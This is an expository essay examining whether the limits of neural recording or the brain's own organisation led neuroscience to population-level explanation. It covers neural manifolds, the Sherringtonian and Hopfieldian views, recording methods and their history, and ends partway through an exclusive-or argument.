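# Did measurement limits or brain structure lead neuroscience to population-level explanation?

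## Background: two ways to explain a brain, and what can be recorded from it

Neuroscientists explain how a brain produces behaviour and thought in two main ways. A circuit-level explanation names particular neurons and the connections between them. A population-level explanation describes the joint activity of many neurons without specifying what each one does. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds* cites a 2003 study of smell in locusts as an early example of the population approach. The approach has since spread to many species and brain regions.

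Researchers disagree about why population-level explanation spread. Some think it spread because cognition consists in the joint activity of large groups of neurons. Others suspect the measurement-limits argument is right, and that neuroscience favours population-level explanation because of what neuroscientists can record rather than because cognition is inherently population-level. In most brains, they can record only a small, noisy sample of the neurons, usually without knowing how those neurons connect, and such data may allow nothing more detailed than a description of the population. People may also settle on these descriptions because they can understand them, whatever the brain is like and however good the recordings become.

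### Three neurons and a ring

A neuron signals by firing spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. Spikes affect other neurons through connections called synapses, which vary in strength and either excite or inhibit the receiving cell. A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it fires per second.

Imagine an animal with three neurons, A, B and C, whose firing rates depend on the direction in which its head points. Neuron A fires fastest at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240. If θ is the heading, let the rates in spikes per second be:

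- A = 10 + 8 cos θ
- B = 10 + 8 cos (θ − 120°)
- C = 10 + 8 cos (θ − 240°)

At a heading of 0 degrees the three rates are 18, 6 and 6. At 60 degrees they are 14, 14 and 2.

The three rates at any moment are the coordinates of a single point in a state space, which has one axis per neuron. As the animal turns, this point traces a trajectory. The same construction works for any number of neurons.

The trajectory in this example is a circle, because the three rates always add up to 30, which keeps the point in one plane, and the point stays a constant distance from the centre of that plane. It never reaches most of the state space. For instance, the three neurons never all fire at 18 together. Neuroscientists call the circle a manifold, which is a lower-dimensional surface (here a curve) that the observed activity stays near.

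Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish three ways to count the dimensions of the activity. The ambient dimensionality is the number of neurons, which is three. The embedding dimensionality is the number of straight directions that the activity occupies, which is two because the circle lies in a plane. The intrinsic dimensionality is the number of quantities needed to say where on the manifold the activity is, which is one because the heading is enough.

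The difference between these numbers grows if C fires fastest at two opposite headings, so that its rate is 10 + 8 cos 2θ. The ring then bends out of its plane like a buckled bicycle wheel and occupies all three straight directions, but a single angle still determines all three rates. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a similar case in recordings from mice, where the activity of head-direction cells in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, forms a twisted ring with one intrinsic dimension and many embedding dimensions. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, gives a case from rats. The joint activity of more than a hundred grid cells, neurons that track the animal's position, occupied about six embedding dimensions but lay on a doughnut-shaped surface with two intrinsic dimensions.

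When neuroscientists say "dimensionality" without qualification, they usually mean the number of independent directions needed to capture a stated share of the variation in activity. The standard tool is principal component analysis, which finds the direction in state space along which activity varies most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on until it reaches the chosen share. Both that share and what counts as "low" are conventions. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, discusses a recording of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, in which 128 dimensions accounted for about 86 per cent of the variance. The scientists who made the recording took this as evidence of high dimensionality. Humphries points out that 128 is about 1 per cent of the possible maximum and could equally be called low.

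Real neurons are rarely as tidy as A, B and C. Many show mixed selectivity, meaning that each responds to a combination of task variables instead of a single one. A neuron might fire for a particular heading only when the animal is running, so its firing rate alone would not reveal either the heading or the speed. The pattern of activity across many such neurons can still reveal both, which is a large part of the state space's appeal.

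Different wiring can produce the same ring. In one brain, A, B and C each excite themselves and inhibit the others, so the three can hold a heading in the dark without outside input. In another, they have no connections with each other, and each copies a signal from elsewhere. Activity in both brains traces the same circle while the animal looks around in daylight. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, show the same for serious models of the head-direction system, where either local excitation among the cells or a particular arrangement of inhibition can produce the ring.

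### The Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views

In 2021 the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer named two positions on how to explain cognition. The Sherringtonian view explains cognition primarily in terms of neurons and their connections. It is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by following signals from neuron to neuron. The Hopfieldian view explains cognition primarily in terms of the spaces formed by populations of neurons, and treats thinking as movement within such a space or a transformation from one space to another. It is named after John Hopfield, who showed in the 1980s how a network of simple units can store memories as stable states of the whole network.

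Both kinds of explanation can be applied to a task in which a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some drifting together and the rest moving at random, and reports the common direction with an eye movement. A Sherringtonian account starts with neurons that respond to leftward or rightward motion. They send signals to other neurons, which add up the difference between the leftward and rightward signals over time, and the eyes move when one group of those neurons reaches a threshold. A Hopfieldian account describes a point moving through a space with one axis for the strength of the motion and another for the coming choice. A single neuron matters in this account only because it helps determine where the point goes.

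Barack and Krakauer illustrate what "first-level" means with a ball that breaks a window. The ball's speed and hardness explain the break, so they are first-level explainers of it. The throw is a second-level explainer because it explains the speed. For a Hopfieldian, the properties of the population's space are first-level explainers of cognition, and neurons and their wiring are second-level. For a Sherringtonian, identified neurons and their connections are first-level, and they produce any pattern across the population.

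Both sides can accept that individual neurons and populations matter. A Sherringtonian can accept that many neurons jointly signal a direction, provided that each has a definite role because of its properties and connections. A Hopfieldian can accept that a few neurons sometimes dominate the population. Two commonly cited findings, that thousands of neurons take part in a decision and that a single neuron can have a very specific response, are therefore compatible with both views.

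The two do differ on one commitment that matters for measurement. Barack and Krakauer say that a trajectory through state space stays the same whichever neurons one samples from the population. If they are right, subsampling (recording only some of the neurons that take part in a computation) does little harm. This is a substantive claim about brains, but it is also very convenient for scientists who have no choice but to subsample.

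The dispute is easy to confuse with an older distinction. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis for an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. For example, a cash register adds prices by carrying digits, and it may do this with gears or a chip.

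Barack and Krakauer describe both the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views at the levels of algorithm and implementation. In the Sherringtonian view, the algorithm is a network of nodes with weighted connections, with the chemistry left out, and cells and synapses implement it. In the Hopfieldian view, the algorithm is a set of representational spaces and movements through them, and the massed activity of neurons implements it. The two views therefore differ in what they take the algorithm to be made of, not just in how much biological detail they include.

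Langdon and colleagues want to use both kinds of explanation. They regard a manifold without a causal mechanism behind it as only a description of neural computation, and they urge neuroscientists to look for the connections that give rise to the manifold. This request is reasonable, but it requires data on both the activity and the wiring of the same neurons.

### What the instruments measure

Drawing a trajectory requires the activity of many neurons over the same period. A circuit-level explanation requires knowing which neurons were recorded, how they connect, and the sign and strength of each connection. Three methods supply most of the evidence at the scale of single cells, but none provides all of this information.

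Electrodes are the most direct method. An extracellular electrode, placed in the tissue beside neurons, picks up the voltage of their spikes. The equipment takes 20,000 or more readings a second, so it can time each spike to within a millisecond, as Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*. The best current probes record several thousand neurons at once. But each contact picks up several neurons together, so software has to assign spikes to cells by the shape of the spikes. This step, called spike sorting, misses some spikes and assigns others to the wrong cell. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* reports that electrodes are also more likely to detect large neurons that fire often. Electrode recordings reveal little about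 how the cells are wired together, because nobody can locate the recorded cells precisely enough to find them again under a microscope.

Calcium imaging records far more cells. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, so researchers give neurons a protein that glows more brightly when calcium is present, and film the glow. Urai, Doiron and colleagues report recordings of up to a million neurons in a mouse, about a tenth of its cortex, in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021). In small transparent animals, the method can cover most of the brain. Researchers can also choose which type of cell glows and record the same cells day after day.

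Most imaging studies film between 1 and 30 frames a second, and the glow fades slowly, so Urai and colleagues call the method a coarse proxy for the timing and rate of spikes. Imaging also rarely reaches deeper than a millimetre. The brightness of the glow is not proportional to the number of spikes either. According to Siegle and colleagues, a trial with a rapid burst can produce a signal ten times larger than a trial with the same number of isolated spikes.

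Such distortions affect conclusions. Siegle and colleagues compared 41,578 imaged neurons from 170 mice with 11,030 neurons recorded by electrodes in 52 mice, all shown the same patterns, photographs and film clips. The two methods gave broadly similar results for which stimuli the neurons responded to most. However, electrodes found that a larger share of neurons responded, while imaging found more selective responses. Converting the electrode data into simulated calcium signals removed only part of these differences. The team had no independent knowledge of how the neurons had really behaved, so it could not treat either method as the standard.

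A slow recording method could also make a population's activity look simpler than it is. Humphries analyzed the activity of 95 neurons recorded from a sea slug and found that longer time steps reduced the number of dimensions needed to describe it.

Electron microscopy shows a brain's wiring but not its activity. Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest complete one so far, which covers a male fruit fly's central nervous system and has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections.

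A connectome usually doesn't include measurements of each connection's strength or sign. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, note that electron microscopy captures very little about transmitters, receptors and ion channels, the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. For the three neurons above, the map would show that A connects to B, but often not how much a spike in A changes B's firing rate.

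The methods can be combined in the same piece of brain. Francis Crick wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) comes close to providing both. The team imaged the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched videos, then cut the same cubic millimetre into nearly 28,000 slices and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

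Even so, the team scanned the volume in 14 sessions over about a week, so the neurons were not all recorded at once. The activity data cover only excitatory cells, and human proofreaders have corrected only a subset of the wiring. The gaps are wider elsewhere. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once in any species.

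A laboratory can draw a trajectory from a few hundred unidentified neurons recorded in an afternoon, but a circuit-level explanation of the same behaviour in a mouse requires measurements that nobody can yet make in full. This difference makes the measurement-limits argument seem plausible at first.

### Cause, justification and organisation

Debates about population-level explanation mix up three questions that have separate answers. The first is what caused neuroscience to adopt population descriptions. The second is whether these descriptions are good explanations, which predict what neurons and animals will do and what would happen if someone intervened. The third is whether cognition itself is organised at the population level.

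The measurement-limits argument addresses only the historical question of why neuroscience adopted population-level explanation, and it is not the only proposed answer. The CCN conference workshop *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023) attributed the rise of the Hopfieldian approach both to recordings from many neurons at once and to the failure of single-cell activity to explain many cognitive phenomena. If that failure is real, it helps justify the change as well as explain it.

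Humphries separates the other two questions. The "weak principle" is that reducing neural activity to a few dimensions is a useful way to make sense of data. The "strong principle" is that the brain computes with those few dimensions, which individual neurons realise noisily. Perich and Narain, in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, lean towards the strong principle when they say that manifolds describe "a meaningful biological entity", the collective states open to a population given its wiring and the animal's behaviour.

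Even if measurement limits did cause the change, population descriptions could still be justified. Physicists described gases by pressure, volume and temperature long before anyone could observe a molecule, because they had little choice. Those descriptions still explain why a sealed can bursts in a fire, and a complete record of every molecule would not make them wrong. An explanation adopted because better measurements were unavailable can turn out to be good or bad, and the way to find out is to test it.

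The same historical answer also would not tell us how cognition is organised. Neurons A, B and C could each drive a separate muscle, with no cell anywhere combining their signals. Their recorded rates would still trace a circle, because all three depend on one angle, and we could use the circle to predict the rate of C from the rates of A and B. But nothing in this animal would use the circle, and the neurons would be organised as three separate lines. In a different animal, downstream cells might respond to the position on the circle given by all three rates together and ignore the individual rates. The behaviour of A, B and C would look the same in both animals, and so would the history of how scientists came to record them.

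If measurement limits did lead neuroscientists to describe populations, the spread of those descriptions among experts is poor evidence that they are true, since the experts had nothing else to work with. But if an origin in limited instruments is enough to discredit a theory, it also discredits older theories based on single neurons. For decades, most experiments recorded one neuron or a few at a time, often chosen because they responded strongly to whatever the experimenter was varying, and Urai and colleagues observe that many influential theories of that period treated the single neuron as the basic unit.

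## The case that measurement limits drove the choice, and the historical record

Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, point out that neuroscientists focused on state-space descriptions in large-scale recordings, where they had no information about how the recorded neurons were connected. The measurement-limits argument extends this observation to a causal claim, that population-level explanation has spread because the available data can support it but can rarely support a circuit-level explanation.

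### Why sparse data favour populations

Recordings sample a very small fraction of the neurons in a brain area. Humphries notes that the primary visual cortex of a mouse has about half a million neurons, so even a recording of 10,000 covers only 2 per cent. A macaque's primary motor cortex has about 50 million neurons, and influential population studies of reaching recorded only tens of them, roughly one in a million.

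Subsampling hinders mapping the connections between neurons more than it hinders counting active cells. If the 10,000 mouse neurons were a random draw from the half million, each neuron would have a 2 per cent chance of being recorded. But a connection can be studied only if both its neurons are recorded, which would happen for 1 connection in 2,500. For a chain of three neurons, the figure is 1 in 125,000. Real recordings do better than this because they sample neurons close together, and neighbours connect more often than distant cells, but they still miss most of any circuit.

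Even when a recording includes both neurons, it usually doesn't show whether they connect. Neuroscientists can look for neurons whose firing rises and falls together. Urai and colleagues say that studies of communication between brain regions often infer connections this way, partly because nobody knows the real ones. But correlation is a poor guide to connection. Two neurons may fire together because one excites the other, because both receive input from a third neuron outside the sample, or because the animal moved. In one version of the three-neuron brain described earlier, A, B and C had no connections with each other, yet their firing rates were closely related because all three followed the heading.

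Noise makes this harder. A neuron that averages 10 spikes per second fires, on average, once every tenth of a second. If its spikes come at random times, it will stay silent in more than a third of such intervals and fire at least twice in about a quarter of them. Researchers usually repeat the trial many times and average the results. Averaging preserves the general rise and fall of the neuron's rate, but it discards information about how a spike in one cell changed the activity of another on a particular trial, which a circuit-level explanation needs most. Gao and Ganguli add that averaging becomes impractical in richer tasks, because the animal may rarely return to the same situation.

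Pooling across neurons reduces the effect of noise. If a hundred neurons each fire about 10 spikes a second and vary independently, together they will fire about 100 spikes in a tenth of a second, typically give or take 10. Real neurons share some of their variation, so pooling helps less than this, but it still gives a usable signal from a single trial.

A neuroscientist with these data can test whether activity follows a certain path through state space, but usually can't test whether a decision depends on certain connections. Evidence therefore accumulates for claims about paths while claims about connections remain speculative, and this would happen even if the brain worked entirely through precise circuits.

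Gao and Ganguli don't go this far. They mention the missing connectivity data in passing and offer no evidence that it caused the focus on state spaces. They would want simple descriptions even if the data were complete. They think a model that included every ion channel and predicted behaviour correctly would not amount to understanding if the only way to get the prediction were to run the model. They also think subsampling can work, since they have proved that under certain conditions a small sample is enough to recover the path.

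The argument is also incomplete, because a lack of wiring data makes circuit-level explanations hard to test but doesn't by itself lead to population-level ones. A neuroscientist without that data could study neurons one at a time, which requires even less information. Explaining why the field moved towards populations in particular requires historical evidence.

### A convenient tool or the way the brain computes

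Humphries's two principles help separate what limited data can justify from what they can't. Under the weak principle, dimension reduction is a convenience. It replaces the activity of thousands of neurons with a few sequences, each combining activity that many neurons share, and treats activity unique to a single neuron as noise. A scientist with a small, noisy sample has good reason to do this, however the brain is organized.

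Dimension reduction is convenient, but it tends to discard the neurons Humphries calls "soloists" because they fire independently of most others. Humphries cites modelling work suggesting that in visual cortex these neurons have the least variable responses to a stimulus. If that is right, the method removes some of the most reliable signals in the data along with the noise.

Under the strong principle, the brain computes with far fewer dimensions than it has neurons. Humphries gives two reasons it might still need so many. Neurons are fragile and synapses are unreliable, so the computation should be able to survive the loss of one cell. A single neuron's spikes can also only approximate a smoothly changing quantity. On this theory, a neuron fires just before a mouse turns left because it contributes heavily to the part of the population's trajectory that means "left", not because it is a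 "left-turn neuron".

Measurement limits support the weak principle but not the strong one, though it is easy to go from accepting the first to assuming the second. Humphries argues that scientists who analyse only a low-dimensional projection of their data implicitly adopt the strong principle.

The data may not settle which principle is right, because someone who favours either one can find support in the same recording. In the mouse recording that needed 128 dimensions, the microscope took only two frames per second, so Humphries argues that the true number could be higher. But the analysis counted only linear dimensions, so the number of intrinsic dimensions could be lower.

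Humphries also lists features of brains that seem unnecessary under the strong principle. One survey found 117 types of neuron in mouse cortex. The branches of a single neuron can perform their own computations. Some neurons that carry signals from a rat's whiskers repeat their spikes with a precision of tens of microseconds. Simulated networks of simple, nearly identical units can reproduce low-dimensional activity without any of these features.

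Population recordings leave out most of these details. Electrodes often don't reveal a neuron's type, calcium imaging blurs the timing of spikes, and most recordings of either kind show little of what happens in a neuron's branches. It is suspicious when a theory doesn't need what its supporters' instruments can't measure. But this doesn't prove the theory wrong, because those details might help keep cells healthy and stable and have little to do with cognition.

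One result counts against the idea that brain activity looks low-dimensional only because instruments are limited. Scientists used calcium imaging to record the responses of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex to 2,800 natural images. Although the sample was small and the method was slow, the responses spread across many dimensions. Humphries concludes that the brain uses both principles, with the best evidence for low dimensions in systems that control simple movements or track simple quantities such as heading.

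### Population ideas came before population recordings

Neuroscientists had the idea of explaining cognition by populations decades before they had large recordings. If the idea had come from missing data, it should have appeared when those recordings did.

Yuste (2015) begins *From the neuron doctrine to neural networks* by remarking that the history of neuroscience is, in a way, the history of its methods. The neuron doctrine, which treats the individual neuron as the nervous system's unit of both structure and function, fits this well. In 1873 Camillo Golgi invented a stain that showed the shapes of isolated neurons in almost complete detail. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used it to argue that the nervous system consists of separate cells. Scientists later used microelectrodes to record individual neurons in living brains, and found neurons with very specific responses. For example, some cells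 in a frog's retina, which became known as "bug detectors", fired when a small object moved past like a fly.

But people trained in this tradition were already thinking about groups of neurons. In the 1930s Rafael Lorente de Nó, a student of Cajal, argued that many parts of the nervous system contain loops of connections, which would let activity keep circulating after a stimulus ended. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb built on this idea and proposed that the brain works by activating groups of neurons, which he called cell assemblies, one after another. Experience would form these assemblies by strengthening the connections between neurons that were repeatedly active together, and activity circulating within an assembly could hold a memory.

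Neither Lorente de Nó nor Hebb could record an assembly, and their reasons for thinking about groups came largely from anatomy. Yuste says that network models from the 1940s became testable only recently, with new optical, electrical and computational tools. Hebb's theory doesn't belong entirely to the Hopfieldian side, because it was also about specific connections. In his theory, an assembly exists only because its members have strengthened the links between them.

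Single-neuron theory reached its most ambitious form in 1972, when the vision scientist Horace Barlow published five "dogmas" about perception, which are reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*. The first was that one can understand the nervous system well enough by describing the activity of single cells, their effects on other cells and their responses to them. The fourth was that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.

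Barlow's dogmas match the instruments of the time, since an electrode that records one cell is well suited to finding cells with specific meanings. But recording more neurons would not have answered the best-known early objection. David Marr agreed with Barlow that nothing else in the brain looks at what the cells are doing, but complained that the first dogma left out the problem the cells are solving.

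### Hopfield's complete network and Georgopoulos's single electrode

John Hopfield's 1982 model is the hardest case for the measurement-limits argument. In its simplest form, each unit is in one of two states, which we can write as +1 and −1, and any two units affect each other with equal strength in both directions. The state of the whole network has a quantity called energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

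Here sᵢ is the state of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs, counting each pair twice. Energy is low when units joined by positive connections are in the same state and units joined by negative connections are in opposite states. The units update one at a time. Each adds up its weighted inputs and takes the state that matches the sign of the total. No update can raise the energy, so the network eventually settles into a state that further updates don't change.

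These stable states are called attractors, and each can serve as a memory. If the network starts with part of a stored pattern, it will often settle into the full one. Yuste notes that the idea came from a model of magnets, in which neighbouring atoms influence each other until they line up.

Hopfield's model specified the strength of every connection and the state of every unit at every moment, without noise. He still explained memory in terms of states of the whole network. The connections determine where the attractors lie, but no single connection or unit holds a memory. Missing measurements therefore can't explain why Hopfield explained memory this way.

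They may still help explain why experimental neuroscientists later found the idea attractive. A model can show that a kind of explanation is coherent without showing that it applies to a brain. In a 2015 exchange about his article, Yuste wrote that the field was still far from rigorously demonstrating any neural network model with causal experiments.

In 1986, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues applied population-level explanation to data from the motor cortex of living monkeys as they reached in different directions. Each neuron fired most for a preferred direction but also fired, less strongly, for many others, so one neuron's firing rate was only a rough guide to where the arm would go. The researchers represented each neuron as an arrow that pointed in its preferred direction and whose length depended on its firing. The sum of these arrows, called the population vector, pointed close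 to the direction of the reach.

For example, when the heading is 60 degrees, neurons A and B from earlier both fire at 14 spikes per second and C fires at 2. A's arrow points to 0 degrees and B's to 120, so their sum points to 60. C's arrow points the opposite way, to 240, but it is much shorter than that sum, so it shortens the total without changing its direction. The total therefore points to 60 degrees, even though none of the three neurons prefers that direction.

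This calculation doesn't require simultaneous recordings. An experimenter could record A on Monday, B on Tuesday and C on Wednesday, as long as the animal repeated the same movements. *The Development and Analysis of Integrated Neuroscience Data* (2016) lists Georgopoulos and colleagues among researchers whose single electrodes allowed them to ask only how individual neurons respond to stimuli and relate to behaviour. That claim seems slightly too strong, given the population vector. Single electrodes ruled out some population questions and made others laborious, but researchers could still assemble a population one cell at a time.

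Recording many neurons together was still rare almost forty years after Hebb proposed his assemblies. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* dates the beginning of multi-electrode recording to around 1950, but progress was slow. In The Scientist's *New and Old Techniques in Modern Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist György Buzsáki recalls that his 1988 recording from 16 sites was the largest yet made in a rat, at a time when recording two cells at once was the norm.

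### Did earlier limits favour the single neuron?

Urai and colleagues give a history that seems to reverse the measurement-limits argument, because in their account better measurements revealed the population that poorer ones had hidden. Researchers first hand-picked cells and built single-neuron theories, as described earlier. Electrode arrays and imaging then recorded cells that nobody had chosen. Researchers expected this to speed up experiments and make their statistics more reliable, but according to Urai and colleagues, they did not expect it to change their theories as much as it did.

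The older method of searching with a single electrode for cells that respond to a chosen stimulus could be misleading. In one study of about 30,000 neurons in mice making visual judgments, only about 18 per cent of the neurons in primary visual cortex responded to the striped patterns on the screen. An experimenter searching for cells that respond to stripes would have passed over the rest. Some of those cells respond to other things. In another study, which used a larger set of images, up to 70 per cent of the neurons recorded in the same area responded to some part of the visual field.

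Yuste makes a related point about "face cells", which respond to pictures of particular people. If only a few neurons out of hundreds of thousands or millions represented a given face, an experimenter who recorded one neuron at a time would need extraordinary luck to find one. Yuste thinks it more likely that many neurons help represent each face.

Some effects can't be seen without recording many neurons simultaneously. When an animal's attention to a task drifts, many neurons become more or less active together. In recordings of one neuron at a time, this looks like random variation between trials. In the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, cells that fired in sequence as an animal moved through a place can later fire in the same order within a fraction of a second. To detect this replay, researchers must time many cells against each other during the same event. Urai and colleagues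 concede that other findings from large recordings could have come from neurons recorded one at a time, as the population vector did.

The objection is right about the number of neurons. The shortage of recorded cells pushed neuroscience away from population-level explanation, so the measurement-limits argument is wrong about the direction of the effect if it relies on small samples alone.

Defenders of the measurement-limits case can reply that early experimenters, who explained behaviour by the responses of individual cells, lacked both large samples and wiring data. Arrays and imaging supplied many more cells but told experimenters little about how those cells connect. This eased the limit on population-level explanation but left the limit on circuit-level explanation mostly in place. Urai and colleagues say that recording many neurons, even with a connectome and good measurements of behaviour,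 will not be enough to understand the brain fully. They suggest that a full description of the network, including the direction and strength of every connection, may also be missing.

The reply is plausible, but it was devised to fit events that were already known. If one shortage of data can explain the neuron doctrine and another can explain population theories, shortages could explain almost any sequence of events. A lack of wiring data also makes a proposed circuit hard to test, but it did not stop earlier scientists from proposing circuits. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had no map of the connections in visual cortex, yet they suggested a pattern of connections that would explain why some cells there respond to edges at a particular angle.

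If the reply is right, we would expect neuroscientists to return to circuit-level explanation once they have data on both activity and wiring. Urai and colleagues give one example from fruit flies. Researchers first found neurons whose joint activity tracks the fly's heading, and later used a connectome to model how particular cells and connections compute its direction of travel. A single example is weak evidence, but it supports the reply.

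### How quickly the counts have grown

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording examined 56 studies from about five decades and found that the number of neurons recorded simultaneously had doubled roughly every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. They compared this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At the rate they found, the number of neurons quadruples in about 15 years, and they forecast recordings of around 1,000 neurons within that time. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, finds that the forecast has largely held.

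Growth may be faster than first estimated. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reports that Stevenson later repeated the analysis with slightly different models and found doubling times of 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions.

Much of the recent growth in electrical recording comes from Neuropixels, thin silicon probes lined with tiny electrodes. Musacchio describes an experiment in which two of them gave access to more than 6,000 recording sites in one mouse. But a site is not a neuron, and a probe records from only hundreds of its sites at a time, switching between them to reach the rest. The University of Washington's *Probe powerfully records neural circuits during behavior* says the probes record hundreds to thousands of neurons simultaneously.

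Imaging has gone much further, reaching the million neurons mentioned earlier. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* describes light-beads microscopy, a method introduced in 2021 that increased the number of neurons scientists could record at once 100-fold. Some other large figures are totals over many separate recordings. Researchers in a mouse study covered by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) recorded more than half a million neurons in 279 brain areas, but not all at once.

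In 2015, Gao and Ganguli used the 7.4-year doubling time to estimate that it would take more than a century to record the million to billion neurons in a typical mammalian circuit for complex behaviour. They meant recordings that capture the timing of single spikes. Calcium imaging has reached a million neurons but does not capture that timing, while electrodes capture it but record far fewer neurons. If a probe records 5,000 neurons today, it would take about eleven more doublings to reach the roughly 10 million in a mouse's cortex, which is 81 years at the original rate and 50 to 62 years at the faster ones. Urai and colleagues suggest that recordings of every neuron in a mouse's brain could be anywhere from two decades to a century away.

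Wiring data for recorded neurons have not grown as steadily. The cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex described earlier is a large advance, but it came from one animal and took years to complete after the recording ended. Newer probes may help in a different way. The Transmitter's *‘Perturb and record’ optogenetics probe aims precision spotlight at brain structures* describes a version of Neuropixels that uses light to change the activity of genetically modified neurons while it records from 960 sites. By changing the activity of some cells and watching others, researchers can learn how cells influence each other, not just how their activity correlates, though they still won't have a list of the connections that carry this influence.

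### Too many neurons can also favour populations

Stevenson and Kording noticed that recording more neurons doesn't help scientists predict a neuron's spikes if they analyse each neuron separately, by asking how its rate depends on a stimulus or movement. Predictions improve if they also use the activity of the other recorded neurons. In data from motor and visual cortex, each doubling of the number of neurons added about the same amount of accuracy, although Musacchio explains that accuracy should level off once a recording includes most of a neuron's inputs.

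The number of possible interactions soon becomes unmanageable. A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. An hour-long recording contains too little information to estimate half a million interactions well. If scientists instead assume that ten shared signals drive the thousand neurons, they need only 10,000 numbers to describe how strongly each signal affects each neuron. Stevenson and Kording identified such models as a way to handle larger recordings, and the models have since become central to population neuroscience.

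This is also a measurement limit, but it differs from the one at the start of the argument. Scientists turned to population descriptions partly because they had recorded too many neurons, for too short a time, to analyse them one by one or in pairs. Recording more neurons in the same amount of time would increase the need to summarise.

### The version that survives

Measurement limits do not account for the origin of population-level explanation. Hebb proposed the idea without population recordings, and Hopfield reached it by studying a model network he knew completely. The small number of neurons that could be recorded does not account for it either, because that shortage had favoured theories about single cells.

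A narrower version of this argument is more convincing. From about the 1990s, neuroscientists working on mammals gained far more data on the joint activity of neurons than on the connections behind it. Population-level explanations became much easier to test, more so than circuit-level explanations of the same behaviour. This would help explain when population-level explanation became common and why it is especially common in research on mammalian cortex, where the gap between the two kinds of data is large.

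Even this version probably describes one cause among several. Over the same decades, computers became cheaper, methods for reducing dimensions improved, and researchers found many neurons whose responses made little sense individually. The order of events can't show how much each of these contributed. Animals such as worms and flies offer a better test, because scientists have recorded most of their neurons or mapped most of their wiring. If lopsided data are the main reason for population-level explanation, researchers studying these animals should rely on it less and rely more on explanations that name particular cells and connections.

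## The case that cognition is carried by populations

Supporters of the Hopfieldian view argue that thinking differs in kind from a reflex. In their view, an account of neurons and connections would not explain thinking even if someone measured all of them, so their case doesn't depend on recordings being incomplete.

Barack and Krakauer, who favour this view, begin with the fact that thoughts are about things. They define cognition as computation over representations, and they set a stricter standard for a representation than neuroscientists usually do. Besides carrying information about the world and guiding behaviour, a signal must be capable of being accurate or inaccurate, combine with other representations, and be able to occur without its usual cause. For example, activity in the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, differs between pictures of aeroplanes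 and pictures of other things. Barack and Krakauer would call this activity a representation of an aeroplane only if it also occurred when someone was planning a trip or telling a story about a flight. They say scientists have yet to gather such evidence.

In Barack and Krakauer's account, a representation is a region of a state space, and some of the explanatory properties belong to the space as a whole. For example, an animal estimating short time intervals does better if it biases its estimates towards the intervals it usually encounters. Researchers found that the neural activity for different intervals lies along a curved manifold. Barack and Krakauer say this curvature, which is not a property of any single neuron, represents the animal's expectations.

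### Exclusive-or

The best-known argument for the view comes from logic. Suppose an animal earns a reward for responding when it hears a tone or sees a light, but not when it gets both or neither. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or.

Let neuron X fire when the tone sounds and neuron Y when the light is on, and write 1 for firing and 0 for silence. A third neuron downstream multiplies X's activity by a weight a and Y's by a weight b, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. To follow the rule, it has to meet four conditions:

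- Neither signal: 0 must not exceed t.
- Tone only: a must exceed t.
- Light only: b must exceed t.
- Both signals: a + b must not exceed t.

No choice of weights and threshold can do this. If a and b each exceed t, their sum exceeds 2t. The first condition makes t zero or more, so 2t is at least as large as t. The sum therefore exceeds t, which breaks the fourth condition.

A drawing shows the same thing. The four situations are the corners of a square in the state space of X and Y, and the two that call for a response are at opposite corners. The downstream neuron's threshold is a straight line across this space, and the neuron fires for every point on one side of it. If both "respond" corners are on that side, the centre of the square must be there too, because it lies halfway between them. But the centre also lies halfway between the other two corners, so if both of those were on the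 other side, the centre would have to be there as well. No straight line can therefore separate the two pairs.

If we add neuron Z, which fires only when both signals are present, the downstream neuron can give X and Y a weight of 1 and Z a weight of −2, and fire when the total exceeds ½.

| Situation | X | Y | Z | X + Y − 2Z | Respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
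| Tone only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Light only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

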